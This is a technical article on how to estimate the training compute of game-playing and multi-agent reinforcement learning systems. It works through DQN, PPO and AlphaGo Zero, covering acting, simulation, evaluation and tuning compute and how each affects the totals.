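# Training compute estimates for game-playing and multi-agent AI systems

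## Training compute and how game-playing systems learn

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. To train a neural network, a developer runs it on many examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition. For a system that learns from photographs or text, anyone who knows the size of the network and the amount of data can estimate the total with a short calculation. Systems that learn to play Go, poker or video games are harder to estimate because they produce their own training data by playing, which also takes arithmetic.

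OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) named three drivers of progress in AI: better algorithms, data and compute. It pointed out that the first two are difficult to measure while compute is unusually easy, which is partly why people track it. In many areas, more compute also seemed to lead predictably to better performance. OpenAI argued that the compute used to train a single model is a better indicator of how powerful the best models are than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre.

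Regulators now use training compute as well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which gives its developer extra duties. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give practical reasons for choosing this measure: a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design, and it rises with cost. They accept that it is an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same capability. They also list self-play, the method behind many game-playing systems, among the techniques that complicate the link between compute and capability.

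### Units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a system. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, a measure of speed that chip makers use to advertise their products. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed.

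A petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a day, which is 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI reported its estimates in this unit and compared it to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. The unit is convenient because it keeps the numbers small. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 116,000 petaflop/s-days.

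Neural networks mostly perform multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Most estimators count a multiply-add as two FLOP, but some papers and software tools count it as one, and a reader who confuses the two will be off by a factor of two. Estimators also generally count every operation equally whatever its precision, even though chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits.

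### Two ways to estimate the total

Operation counting starts from the network itself:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × number of epochs

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and an epoch is one cycle through the whole set of training examples. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. In the backward pass, the computer compares the output with the right answer, then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to find out how each weight should change. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass.

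The factor of 3 is a rule of thumb. According to Epoch AI's guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the first layer can skip one of the two backward calculations, while training in very small batches adds a noticeable amount of compute for updating the weights. An appendix to the guide uses 3.5 for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Some game-playing systems have recurrent networks, but using 3.5 instead of 3 raises the estimate by only about 17 percent.

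If the developer has not published the compute for a forward pass, an estimator can take it as twice the number of connections in the network, since each connection needs one multiplication and one addition. In a typical language model, each weight makes one connection per token (a word or piece of a word), so the whole formula simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens, where the parameters are the weights. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This shortcut fails for many game-playing networks. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images and boards, applies the same weights at every position, so on a 19 × 19 Go board one weight can be used 361 times in a single pass. Counting parameters would then understate the compute by a factor of hundreds.

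The hardware method ignores the network and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure in FLOP/s for the number format in use. Utilization is the share of that peak the run achieves, which is always below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent for graphics chips (GPUs) and 17 percent for ordinary processors (CPUs). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives a typical range of 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

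AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, lets one see the two methods side by side. OpenAI worked it out both ways. The network needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds per forward pass, and its developers trained it for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

The developers also reported that training took "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s:

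2 × 5.5 days × 0.00158 × 0.33 = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The inputs OpenAI printed multiply out to 0.0056 and 0.0057, slightly different from its printed results, presumably because of rounding, so the two estimates are if anything closer than they look. The match is partly luck, though, because nobody measured the 33 percent utilization. In its own experiments on single GPUs with image networks, Epoch AI found utilization from 30 to 75 percent, which would put the hardware estimate for AlexNet between 0.0052 and 0.013.

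In other comparisons, the two estimates agree more closely. OpenAI published both for four more systems, and the widest gap was a factor of about 1.4 (22 against 31 petaflop/s-days, for a project that searched automatically for good network designs). Epoch AI found no gap above a factor of 1.7 among the models it checked, and Erben and colleagues report an average of about 1.4 over 23 estimates. For Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, the worked example in Epoch AI's *Records* gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10^23 from counting. This difference is well within the factor of two to three that OpenAI was aiming for. But none of the five systems that OpenAI checked both ways plays a game, so the agreement is weaker evidence for systems that do.

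Estimators also disagree about which method to trust more. Epoch AI prefers operation counting whenever there is enough information, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. This method covers everything the chips did, including unusual procedures that a simple formula would miss, and doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. However, it cannot separate one use of a chip from another. The European Commission lets developers choose, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

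### Learning by playing

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by acting, receiving a reward or penalty, and adjusting itself so that the actions that worked become more likely. DQN, with which the AI company DeepMind learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen, shows the process in a simple form. Its training is a loop:

1. Play. The network takes in the screen and picks a move, and the game produces the next screen and perhaps some points.
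2. Store. The program saves the screen, the move and the result in a memory called a replay buffer.
3. Update. The program draws a batch of saved moments from the buffer, runs the network forward and backward on them, and changes the weights.
4. Play again, with the changed network.

*Doing More with More* (Stooke and Abbeel, 2019), a survey of large reinforcement learning projects, describes the original set-up as one CPU running one copy of the game and one GPU doing the training. This set-up processed about 230 frames of play per second, so 200 million frames took about ten days.

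Later systems split the loop between many machines. An actor is a process that plays the game, using a copy of the network to choose its moves. The learner updates the weights and periodically sends fresh copies to the actors. The simulator, or environment, is the program that runs the game. A rollout is a stretch of experience that an actor produces, such as one complete game. Acting compute is used to choose moves, environment compute to run the game, and learning compute to perform the forward and backward passes that change the network.

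The hardware method's estimate depends on which chips run the actors and the learner. Ape-X, a successor to DQN, used 376 CPU cores to generate play for a single GPU and reached about 50,000 frames per second. Multiplying that one GPU by the training time counts almost only the learner. Stooke and Abbeel's own system, Accel RL, used its GPUs both to choose moves and to train, so the same calculation also counts the acting. Two systems that learn the same game in much the same way could therefore have rather different totals because their actors run on different chips.

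Three further techniques increase the computation behind each piece of experience or the number of networks in training. In self-play, the system plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so it has an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage and does not need human games. In tree search, the system examines possible continuations before choosing a move, and the network evaluates the positions they reach. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from self-play, ran 1,600 simulated continuations for every move in its training games.

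In multi-agent training, several networks learn at the same time as teammates or opponents. DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a three-dimensional video game. Each agent had its own GPU for learning, and about 2,000 CPUs ran the matches for all of them. Periodically, the weights of a stronger agent replaced those of a weaker one, with slightly altered training settings. The amount of hardware needed for this kind of training grows with the number of agents, even if the developer keeps only the best one.

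### Data that the run has to make

Language and vision models ordinarily train on data that already exist. AlexNet's 1.2 million photographs existed before its training run began, and its training compute doesn't include the work of taking them. A game-playing system starts with little or no data and must generate examples during training. Those examples also depend on the network's current skill, since a beginner's games contain different positions from an expert's.

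This makes the counting formula hard to apply, because the formula multiplies examples by epochs, and without a fixed set of examples there are no epochs in the usual sense. An estimator can use the number of updates and the batch size instead, as OpenAI did for DQN. DQN's layers add up to about 2.55 million multiply-adds per forward pass. Multiplying by 2, by 3, by 5 million updates and by 32 examples per update gives roughly 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. OpenAI's published figure is 2.7 × 10^-5 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of AlexNet's.

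OpenAI's estimate counts only the compute used for learning. It leaves out the forward passes that chose the moves and the compute for running the Atari games. DQN normally uses each stored moment for learning eight times, according to Stooke and Abbeel. Each use takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so learning takes about 24 times as much compute as choosing the moves, and including the moves would add about 4 percent to the estimate.

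With tree search, by contrast, generating training games takes far more compute than learning from them. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move in AlphaGo Zero's training games took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and learning from it took about 10^11. A calculation like OpenAI's for DQN would therefore miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Sources differ on which of these amounts to include in the total, and for a system like AlphaGo Zero, that choice can affect the estimate more than every other source of error.

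The two main collections of estimates come from OpenAI and Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2018 analysis charted 15 systems from AlexNet onwards, using one or both methods and checking most of the results with the original developers. Four of the 15 play games: DQN, a bot for one-on-one matches in the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. The appendix shows the arithmetic for DQN but not for the other three, which are far larger. Epoch AI maintains a public database of more than 3,700 models from 1950 to the present, with notes on how its staff reached individual figures. In late 2026, 1,429 of those models had a training compute estimate.

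## Deciding what to count when a system makes its own training data

A training run that produces its own data involves several kinds of computation, and estimators have no common rule for which ones to count. Everyone counts updating the network. Each estimator must then decide whether to count choosing moves, running the game, playing evaluation games, earlier training on human data, earlier models that served as teachers, or runs that the developer restarted or threw away.

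Epoch AI's guide recommends leaving out the runs in which researchers tried different versions of a system, partly because the final version's training matters most for reproducing the result. An estimator can apply the same reasoning to all other computation and count only what someone would have to redo to repeat the final run from its published recipe. This test settles most cases, but it doesn't measure the compute used by the whole project.

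### Choosing moves

Acting compute should clearly be counted, since without moves there is nothing to learn from. The argument for leaving it out is that acting only collects data, and nobody adds the work of taking photographs to the total for an image network. However, a second team can download existing photographs, while reusing existing moves would change the experiment, because each version of the network has to play its own games.

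Researchers differ on whether to count the compute used for acting. OpenAI left it out of its DQN estimate. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) counted both acting and learning in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, a study of how the performance of game-playing networks grows with compute. All three also worked at OpenAI, so the convention can differ even within one company.

A short formula gives the size of the difference. Suppose that a forward pass takes F operations and that the system makes D decisions during training. Let s be the number of forward passes behind each decision, and r the average number of times each decision serves as a training example. Then:

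acting compute = D × s × F

learning compute = D × r × 3F

acting ÷ learning = s / (3r)

The value of r is the number of updates times the batch size, divided by the number of decisions. This average covers all decisions, including any the learner never used, so r can be below 1.

The formula assumes that acting and learning use the same network. If the actors run a smaller network than the learner, the ratio shrinks in proportion to the compute needed for a forward pass. The formula also assumes that each training example takes exactly three forward passes' worth of compute, which isn't true of every method. Acting uses more compute than learning when s is greater than 3r. A system that makes one forward pass per decision would have to discard more than two thirds of its experience to cross that threshold, while AlphaGo Zero far exceeds it because of its tree search.

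Atari systems usually choose a move on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so 40 million frames contain 10 million decisions. Counting frames as decisions therefore overstates acting compute by a factor of four.

### DQN worked through

OpenAI's compute figure for DQN assumes 5 million updates of 32 examples each. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced DQN, defines an epoch as 50,000 updates, or about 30 minutes of training. At that rate, 5 million updates take 100 epochs, or roughly 50 hours. Adding the compute used to choose moves requires the number of moves per update, and the sources disagree on that number.

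The paper's pseudocode shows one update after every move, which makes r equal to 32. *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (2019) describes the original system the same way and says that later papers updated only after every fourth move, which reduced r to 8. According to *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), however, the original code, unlike the pseudocode, already updated only after every fourth move. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) also describes DQN as updating every fourth move, but expresses this as a "replay ratio" of 1/4, the number of updates per move, which must be multiplied by the batch size of 32 to give r.

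The 2013 paper's totals don't settle the value of r. The paper reports 10 million frames of training, which is two frames for each of OpenAI's 5 million updates. If the network chose a move on every one of those frames, r is 16. If the total includes skipped frames, the network chose only one move for every two updates, and r is 64.

The answer hardly affects the total. With one forward pass per move, each move between updates adds 1/96 of the learning compute. One move per update adds 1.0 percent, two add 2.1 percent, and four add about 4 percent, the figure given earlier. The true figures are slightly lower because DQN made at least a tenth of its moves at random to explore the game, and a random move needs no forward pass.

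The estimate also omits a larger amount of compute from learning. DQN's network predicts how much reward will follow each possible move. To train on a stored move, the program compares the prediction with a target, which is the reward received plus the network's highest prediction for the next screen. That second prediction requires another forward pass, so each example takes about as much compute as four forward passes instead of three. This adds a third to the estimate, far more than acting does.

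Two smaller corrections pull in opposite directions. OpenAI assumed that the network takes in three images at a time, whereas Mnih and colleagues gave it the last four. On the other hand, the first layer can skip one of its two backward calculations, and in this small network the first layer accounts for more than half of the arithmetic. Applying the changes one after another gives:

| Change | Running total (10^15 FLOP) |
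|---|---|
| OpenAI's inputs | 2.45 |
| Four input images instead of three | 2.85 |
| Extra forward pass for the target | 3.80 |
| First layer skips one backward calculation | 3.27 |
| Choosing moves, at one to four per update | 3.30 to 3.39 |

The result is about 1.4 times the starting figure, which is within OpenAI's intended margin of error, so leaving out the acting was harmless for DQN. Checking the training step would improve the estimate more than including the acting would.

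### Methods that reuse less

DQN can learn from moves it made long ago with different weights, whereas on-policy methods learn only from moves made by the current version of the network, or one very close to it, and then discard them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known on-policy method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which was designed to go over the same batch of experience several times safely.

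In the Atari experiments, eight actors each made 128 decisions, and the program learned from all 1,024 three times before collecting new ones. Choosing the moves took 1,024 forward passes, and learning from the resulting 3,072 examples took the equivalent of 9,216 forward passes. Acting therefore added about 11 percent to the compute used for learning, which matches the formula for s = 1 and r = 3.

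Knowing the method isn't enough to determine r. Schulman and colleagues used ten passes over the data for one set of simulated robots and fifteen for another, so acting adds only 3 and 2 percent to the learning compute. Hilton and colleagues used each decision only once when they trained agents for one-on-one matches of Dota 2 with a version of PPO. They counted two forward passes and one backward pass per decision, so acting came to a third of the learning compute and a quarter of the total. For a recurrent layer of 1,024 units, their formula gives 67 million FLOP per decision, of which choosing the move takes 17 million.

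Their other experiments include a set of simple video games, for which they used a relative of PPO that makes seven training passes over its data. They counted nine forward and seven backward passes per decision. One forward pass chooses the move and seven are part of the training passes, which leaves one for the method's own overhead. Acting therefore takes 1/22 as much compute as learning, close to the shortcut formula's estimate of 1/21.

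Reuse can also fall because the actors generate frames faster than the learner trains on them. According to Stooke and Abbeel, Ape-X trained on 38,800 frames per second while its actors generated 50,000, so r is about 0.78 and acting takes about 43 percent as much compute as learning. Although Ape-X learns much like DQN and has no search, an estimate that covered only its updates would leave out nearly a third of the network's arithmetic.

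| System | Uses of each decision (r) | Acting compared with learning |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, one move per update | 32 | 1% |
| PPO, simulated humanoids | 15 | 2% |
| PPO, simpler simulated robots | 10 | 3% |
| DQN, four moves per update | 8 | 4% |
| PPO, Atari | 3 | 11% |
| One-on-one Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues | 1 | 33% |
| Ape-X | 0.78 | 43% |

All the rows assume one forward pass per decision and three per training example.

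A developer can choose r within limits. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes stored experience as a way to spend more computation on learning without collecting more data. But more reuse doesn't always help. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, doubling the number of updates per move made the paper's new method play worse. An estimator therefore has to find the value of r that the developer used, and can't assume it was as high as possible.

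### Running the game

Environment compute also passes the reproduction test, but estimators usually leave it out. The game normally runs on CPUs, and much of the work isn't floating-point arithmetic. For example, an Atari emulator imitates an 8-bit chip, and a Go program has to work out which stones a move captures. Developers rarely report how many operations their simulators perform, so estimators often have no figure to start from.

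The lack of data seems the strongest of these reasons. The kind of arithmetic is a weaker reason because Epoch AI's database already records integer operations for older models whose relevant computation used them.

For Atari, leaving out the emulator's computation makes little difference. Mnih and colleagues note that advancing the emulator by one step takes much less computation than choosing a move. Choosing moves was only a few percent of DQN's total, so even at four emulator steps per move, the emulator can't have added much.

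Other simulators are much more demanding. In *RL-Scope*, Gleeson, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) built a tool that records which part of a training program is running at each moment. They used it on several methods for teaching a simulated two-legged figure to walk, on a machine with one CPU and one GPU. Simulation took 67 percent of the training time for A2C, an on-policy method that uses its data once, and 46 percent for PPO. It took 13 percent for SAC and 11 percent for DDPG, which store and reuse their data. Reusing data therefore reduces the share of time spent on simulation, as it does the share spent on acting, because the system needs less new play for each update.

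These shares of time don't translate directly into shares of FLOP. A GPU can do far more arithmetic per second than a CPU, so a simulator that takes up half of a run's time may account for a small part of the run's operations. In Gleeson and colleagues' comparison of software packages, the GPU was computing for at most 14 percent of the training time.

The hardware method can overstate compute if it relies on reported GPU utilization. Gleeson and colleagues also examined Minigo, an open re-creation of AlphaGo Zero, with 16 processes playing games in parallel. The processes ran for up to 5,080 seconds, but each ran computations on the GPU for only about 20 seconds. Even if those stretches never overlapped, the GPU was busy for about 6 percent of the time. The chip maker's standard monitoring tool nevertheless showed 100 percent utilization, because it counts a whole sampling period as busy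 if any GPU program ran during it. Treating that reading as the share of peak speed would overstate the compute by a factor of at least 16.

Some physics simulators run on the GPU. In that case, the hardware method includes the simulator's computation, because chip-hours cover everything the chip did, while a count of the network's operations leaves it out. The two methods could then disagree even if the estimator knew the utilization exactly. Similarly, A3C, an early Atari method, ran the games, chose the moves and updated the network on the same 16 CPU cores, so an estimator can't tell from the hardware alone how much computation went to each.

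Hilton and colleagues suggest a way to include the environment without counting its operations. They express the cost of simulating one game step as the size of a network that would cost the same to run. If N is the size of the real network, N_e the size of the equivalent one and E the number of game steps, the total is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. A simulator that costs as much to run as a network of 100,000 parameters would add 10 percent to the total for a network of one million parameters.

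They also worked out how best to use a fixed budget under this formula, and found that it is usually inefficient to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment, except on very small budgets. If developers follow this, the environment should use a modest share of the compute in the largest runs. But they can't always freely choose their network, and the Dota 2 project described by Stooke and Abbeel had about 500 CPU cores generating play for each GPU. For a run like that, an estimator who leaves out the environment should at least say so.

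### Evaluation games

Developers also have their systems play games just to measure how well they play. After each epoch, Mnih and colleagues had DQN play 10,000 steps to measure its score. The network trained on 1.6 million examples per epoch, so the evaluation added only about 0.2 percent to the compute. Neither OpenAI's estimate for DQN nor the count by Hilton and colleagues includes evaluation games.

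Evaluation games are part of training if their results decide which version of the network generates the next games or which opponents it meets. Someone repeating the run would have to play them too, so an estimate should include them. If the games are only used to chart progress, leaving them out is reasonable and rarely changes the estimate much.

### Human data and earlier models

Some systems begin reinforcement learning with weights that have already been trained. Stooke and Abbeel note that the versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero first learned to imitate human games, then improved through reinforcement learning. The second stage started from the first stage's weights, so repeating the run would require both. Leaving out the first stage would also make the comparison with AlphaGo Zero unfair, because AlphaGo Zero had to learn by playing what the earlier versions learned from human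 games.

Epoch AI's guide recommends counting pretraining, and its current documentation extends the rule to any pretrained model that becomes a component of the new one. Epoch records finetuning, the later training of an already trained model, in a separate column. This division suits a language model with a brief second stage, but it fits less well when the second stage consists of millions of games of self-play, because a strict reading could move most of the compute out of the main figure.

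The objection to counting pretraining is that it can lead to double counting. If ten systems start from the same base model, each system's total is correct, but adding the totals counts the base model's compute ten times. Anyone estimating how much compute an industry used has to subtract the repeats, but this isn't necessary when comparing individual systems.

It is harder to decide whether to count the training of a teacher, an earlier model whose moves or judgements a new network learns to imitate without taking over its weights. Because the weights aren't reused, the teacher is not a component in the ordinary sense, and Epoch AI's rule doesn't clearly cover it. The case for counting its training is that the student could not have learned the same things without it. However, the teacher may itself have had a teacher, and its developer may have built it for an entirely different purpose.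 A reasonable compromise is to count the forward passes the teacher made to produce data for this run, and to report the teacher's own training separately. Legal rules for language models have to make a similar distinction.

### Restarts, tuning and failed runs

When a run crashes and its developer resumes from a saved copy of the weights, the work up to that save is part of the final system. The work between the save and the crash is lost, and a repeat without the crash wouldn't need it. An estimate based on total chip time will include the lost work, but one based on the number of updates may not.

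Tuning runs are trial runs in which researchers compare settings or designs. Epoch AI advises against counting them, partly for reproducibility and partly because developers seldom report them. They can use a lot of compute. Stooke and Abbeel warn that research takes "significant multiples" of the compute they list for finished systems. In a small example, Schulman and colleagues compared 11 settings of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, running each setting three times per task. Only 21 of the 231 runs used the winning setting.

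The rule treats similar work differently depending on whether a program or a person does it. For Neural Architecture Search, in which a program searched for network designs, OpenAI counted the training of all 12,800 networks tried. If people had tried the same designs by hand, Epoch AI's rule would count only the training of the last one. Similarly, the total for the Capture the Flag agents includes the tuning of their training settings because it happened during the run itself, while DQN's total excludes such tuning.

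It is reasonable to count the compute used for an automatic search but not the compute used to find settings by hand. Anyone repeating the work would have to run the search again, because it is part of the published method, but could take the hand-found settings from the paper. However, the totals for finished systems then don't show how much compute it took to invent them, and the difference is probably largest for new methods that needed the most trial and error.

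### What an estimate should state

Most of these choices are defensible as long as the reader can see them. An estimate for a system that learns by playing should state:

- what the number covers: one network, several, or every run in a paper. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games, and OpenAI's figure is for one.
- which parts are included, and a rough size for each omitted part where the estimator can work one out.
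- the operations in one forward pass, whether a multiply-add counts as one or two, and whether the actors and the learner use the same network.
- the number of decisions (not frames), the forward passes behind each one, and how many times the learner used each one.
- how many passes each training example takes, including any for computing targets.
- where the game ran, on which chips, and whether the estimate includes it.
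- where the starting weights came from, and whether the total includes the training of earlier models.
- how the estimator treated restarts, tuning runs and failed runs.

For DQN, such a statement could be as short as this: "Learning took about 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP for one network trained on one game from random weights, including the passes that compute targets. Choosing moves took another 0.03 to 0.12 × 10^15 FLOP. These figures exclude the emulator, evaluation games and tuning runs."

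## Counting operations: AlphaGo Zero worked through

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, first for about three days and then, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Nature*, 2017) describes both runs. It doesn't state the training compute, but it gives almost all the inputs for an operation count. The longer run produced the stronger player and accounts for most of the compute.

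### The 40-day run

The network reads a Go position as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 × 19, which record where the stones stood over the last eight positions and whose turn it is. The stack then goes through 79 convolutional layers: one at the entrance and 39 blocks of two. Each layer has 256 filters, small sets of weights that each cover a 3 × 3 patch of all 256 grids from the layer before. Counting a multiply-add as two FLOP:

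361 points × 9 × 256 × 256 × 2 = 4.26 × 10^8 FLOP per layer

4.26 × 10^8 × 79 layers = 3.36 × 10^10 FLOP per forward pass

This is about 1 percent too high, because the first layer has 17 input grids, not 256. The small layers at the end, which produce the network's two outputs, add almost nothing.

Each of the 1,600 simulations behind a move starts at the current position and follows moves that have looked good so far or that the search has hardly tried, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, estimating who will win and which replies are likely, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there. One simulation therefore takes about one forward pass. Before the evaluation, the program rotates or mirrors the position at random, but it evaluates only one of the eight orientations, so the count isn't multiplied by eight.

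29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.36 × 10^10 = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report the figure of 29 million games. They state the 1,600 simulations in their general description of self-play and for the three-day run, but don't repeat the number for the 40-day run. The 211 moves come from a blog analysis, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), which uses that figure as the average length of a Go game.

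For learning, the paper gives 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.36 × 10^10 = 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP

Self-play took about 500 times as much compute as learning. The ratio s / (3r) gives the same result, since the learner used each position about once on average.

After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 evaluation games against the best one so far, again with 1,600 simulations a move, and replaced it in self-play if it won more than 55 percent of them. These games decided which network generated the training data, so they count as training. The 3,100 evaluations add up to 1.24 million games, or 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 4 percent of the compute used for self-play and more than 20 times the compute used for learning.

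The same steps work for the three-day run, which had 39 convolutional layers, 4.9 million games and 700,000 batches:

| | 40-day run | Three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 3.4 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| Self-play | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Evaluation games | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Learning | 6.4 × 10^20 | 7.1 × 10^19 |
| Total (FLOP) | 3.4 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^22 |

DeepMind used the three-day run's network to tune the search settings for the 40-day run. The reproduction test excludes the three-day run from the total as tuning, although a second team couldn't copy every setting. Brian Lee (2017) points out in his analysis, *AlphaGo Zero*, that DeepMind's paper omits the constant that controls how widely the search explores. Including the three-day run would add about 8 percent to the total for the 40-day run.

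### Checking the three-day run against the hardware

The compute estimate for learning is easy to check because the paper reports the hardware. Learning ran on 64 GPUs, so 7.1 × 10^19 FLOP over three days comes to 4.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. That rate is plausible, since OpenAI lists peaks of 6 to 8.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for GPUs of that period.

Self-play compute is harder to estimate because Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues don't give the number of machines. They give the search time, about 0.4 seconds a move, and two analysts worked backwards from it. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* multiplies 4.9 million games by 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, divides by 72 hours, and gets 1,595 machines. It assumes each machine had four TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips), for a total of 6,380 TPUs. Lee uses 5 million games and 250 moves per game, assumes one TPU per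 search, and gets about 2,000 TPUs. Lee also reports that Aja Huang, one of the paper's authors, confirmed the number.

Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give the first TPU's peak speed as 92 trillion operations per second. The two chip counts then imply very different utilization:

2.7 × 10^22 ÷ (6,380 × 259,200 seconds × 92 × 10^12) = 18 percent

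2.7 × 10^22 ÷ (2,000 × 259,200 seconds × 92 × 10^12) = 58 percent

The higher figure is probably right. Jouppi and colleagues measured six programs on the TPU and name AlphaGo among them. One program was almost certainly an earlier AlphaGo network, because it performs 2,888 multiply-adds per weight, exactly the number needed to process eight boards of 361 points. AlphaGo Zero also evaluated positions eight at a time. The program Jouppi and colleagues measured ran at 86 trillion operations per second while the chip was working. Exchanging data with the host computer added 51 percent to the time, reducing the average to about 57 trillion, or 62 percent of peak.

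The four-TPU assumption seems to come from a misreading. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mention a machine with four TPUs when they describe AlphaGo Zero's matches against other programs, not its training games.

AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, gives independent evidence. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that 5,000 first-generation TPUs played 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, at 200 milliseconds a move. That leaves time for 146 moves a game if each search used one TPU, but only 36 if it used four, which is far too few for a game of Go.

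This comparison is a weaker test of the operation count than it looks, though. Both analysts derived their chip numbers from the same games and thinking times, so it mostly shows that one TPU could evaluate 1,600 positions in 0.4 seconds. The only independent evidence is Huang's confirmation, which is second-hand. If it is right, the three-day run can't have used more than 4.8 × 10^22 operations, the most that 2,000 chips could do in that time. The count is well below that limit, but the hardware data would also be consistent with half as many evaluations, which would put utilization at 29 percent.

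The number of chips assumed also affects cost estimates. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates $3.0 million for the three-day run and $35.4 million for the 40-day run, based on Google's March 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour. With one TPU per search instead of four, the estimates fall to about $0.7 million and $9 million. These are the amounts an outsider would have paid to repeat the runs. DeepMind's own costs were probably lower because the rental price includes Google's margin.

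### Integer operations

The TPU's peak of 92 trillion operations per second is for 8-bit integer operations, not floating-point ones. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the chip runs at half speed when either the weights or the values passing through the network have 16 bits, and at quarter speed when both do. To reach the three-day count, each of 2,000 chips would have to perform 53 trillion operations per second. That is above the half-speed limit of 46 trillion, so if the count and the number of chips are both right, self-play must have used 8-bit integers.

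A strict reading of "FLOP" would therefore cover only the learning on GPUs, and the 40-day total would drop from 3.4 × 10^23 to 6.4 × 10^20. The lower figure would be a poor measure of the run, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions in either format, and a team repeating the work on GPUs would do them in floating point. It makes more sense to include the integer operations, as Epoch AI does for older models, and mention them in the notes. The total then measures how much arithmetic the run did, but it is a weaker guide to cost, because 8-bit arithmetic needs much less energy and chip area.

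### Where the count could be wrong

AlphaZero also shows that this kind of count can be too high. Its network was the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, and it used 800 simulations a move. At 211 moves a game, its self-play comes to 5.9 × 10^22 operations, but 5,000 TPUs at peak speed could perform only 5.6 × 10^22 in 34 hours. Either the games were shorter than 211 moves or the network evaluated fewer positions than the simulation count suggests, and both are likely.

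**Game length.** The total is proportional to the number of moves, so 150 moves a game would give 2.3 × 10^23 operations for the 40-day run's self-play, and 300 would give 4.7 × 10^23. Many games were shortened because AlphaGo Zero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold, though it played a tenth of its games to the end as a check that it wasn't resigning too early. But computer programs play on after humans would stop and count. The robotics researcher Eric Jang estimates that a game lasts 250 to 300 moves under the scoring rules that programs use (*Eric Jang*, interview by Dwarkesh Patel, 2026).

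Early games were probably much longer than average. An untrained network playing almost at random rarely makes the two consecutive passes that end a game, so many games may have continued to the limit of 722 moves. Even if the first million games had all reached the limit, they would have added only 8 percent to the 40-day total.

After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the search tree that follows from the move it played and starts the next search from there. If it then runs 1,600 new simulations, the operation count doesn't change. If 1,600 is instead a limit on the size of the whole tree, the kept positions replace new evaluations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues don't specify which. The second reading is plausible because KataGo, a later open-source Go program, stops its searches when the tree reaches a set size. Under that reading, if half of each tree survived, the estimate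 for self-play would fall by half.

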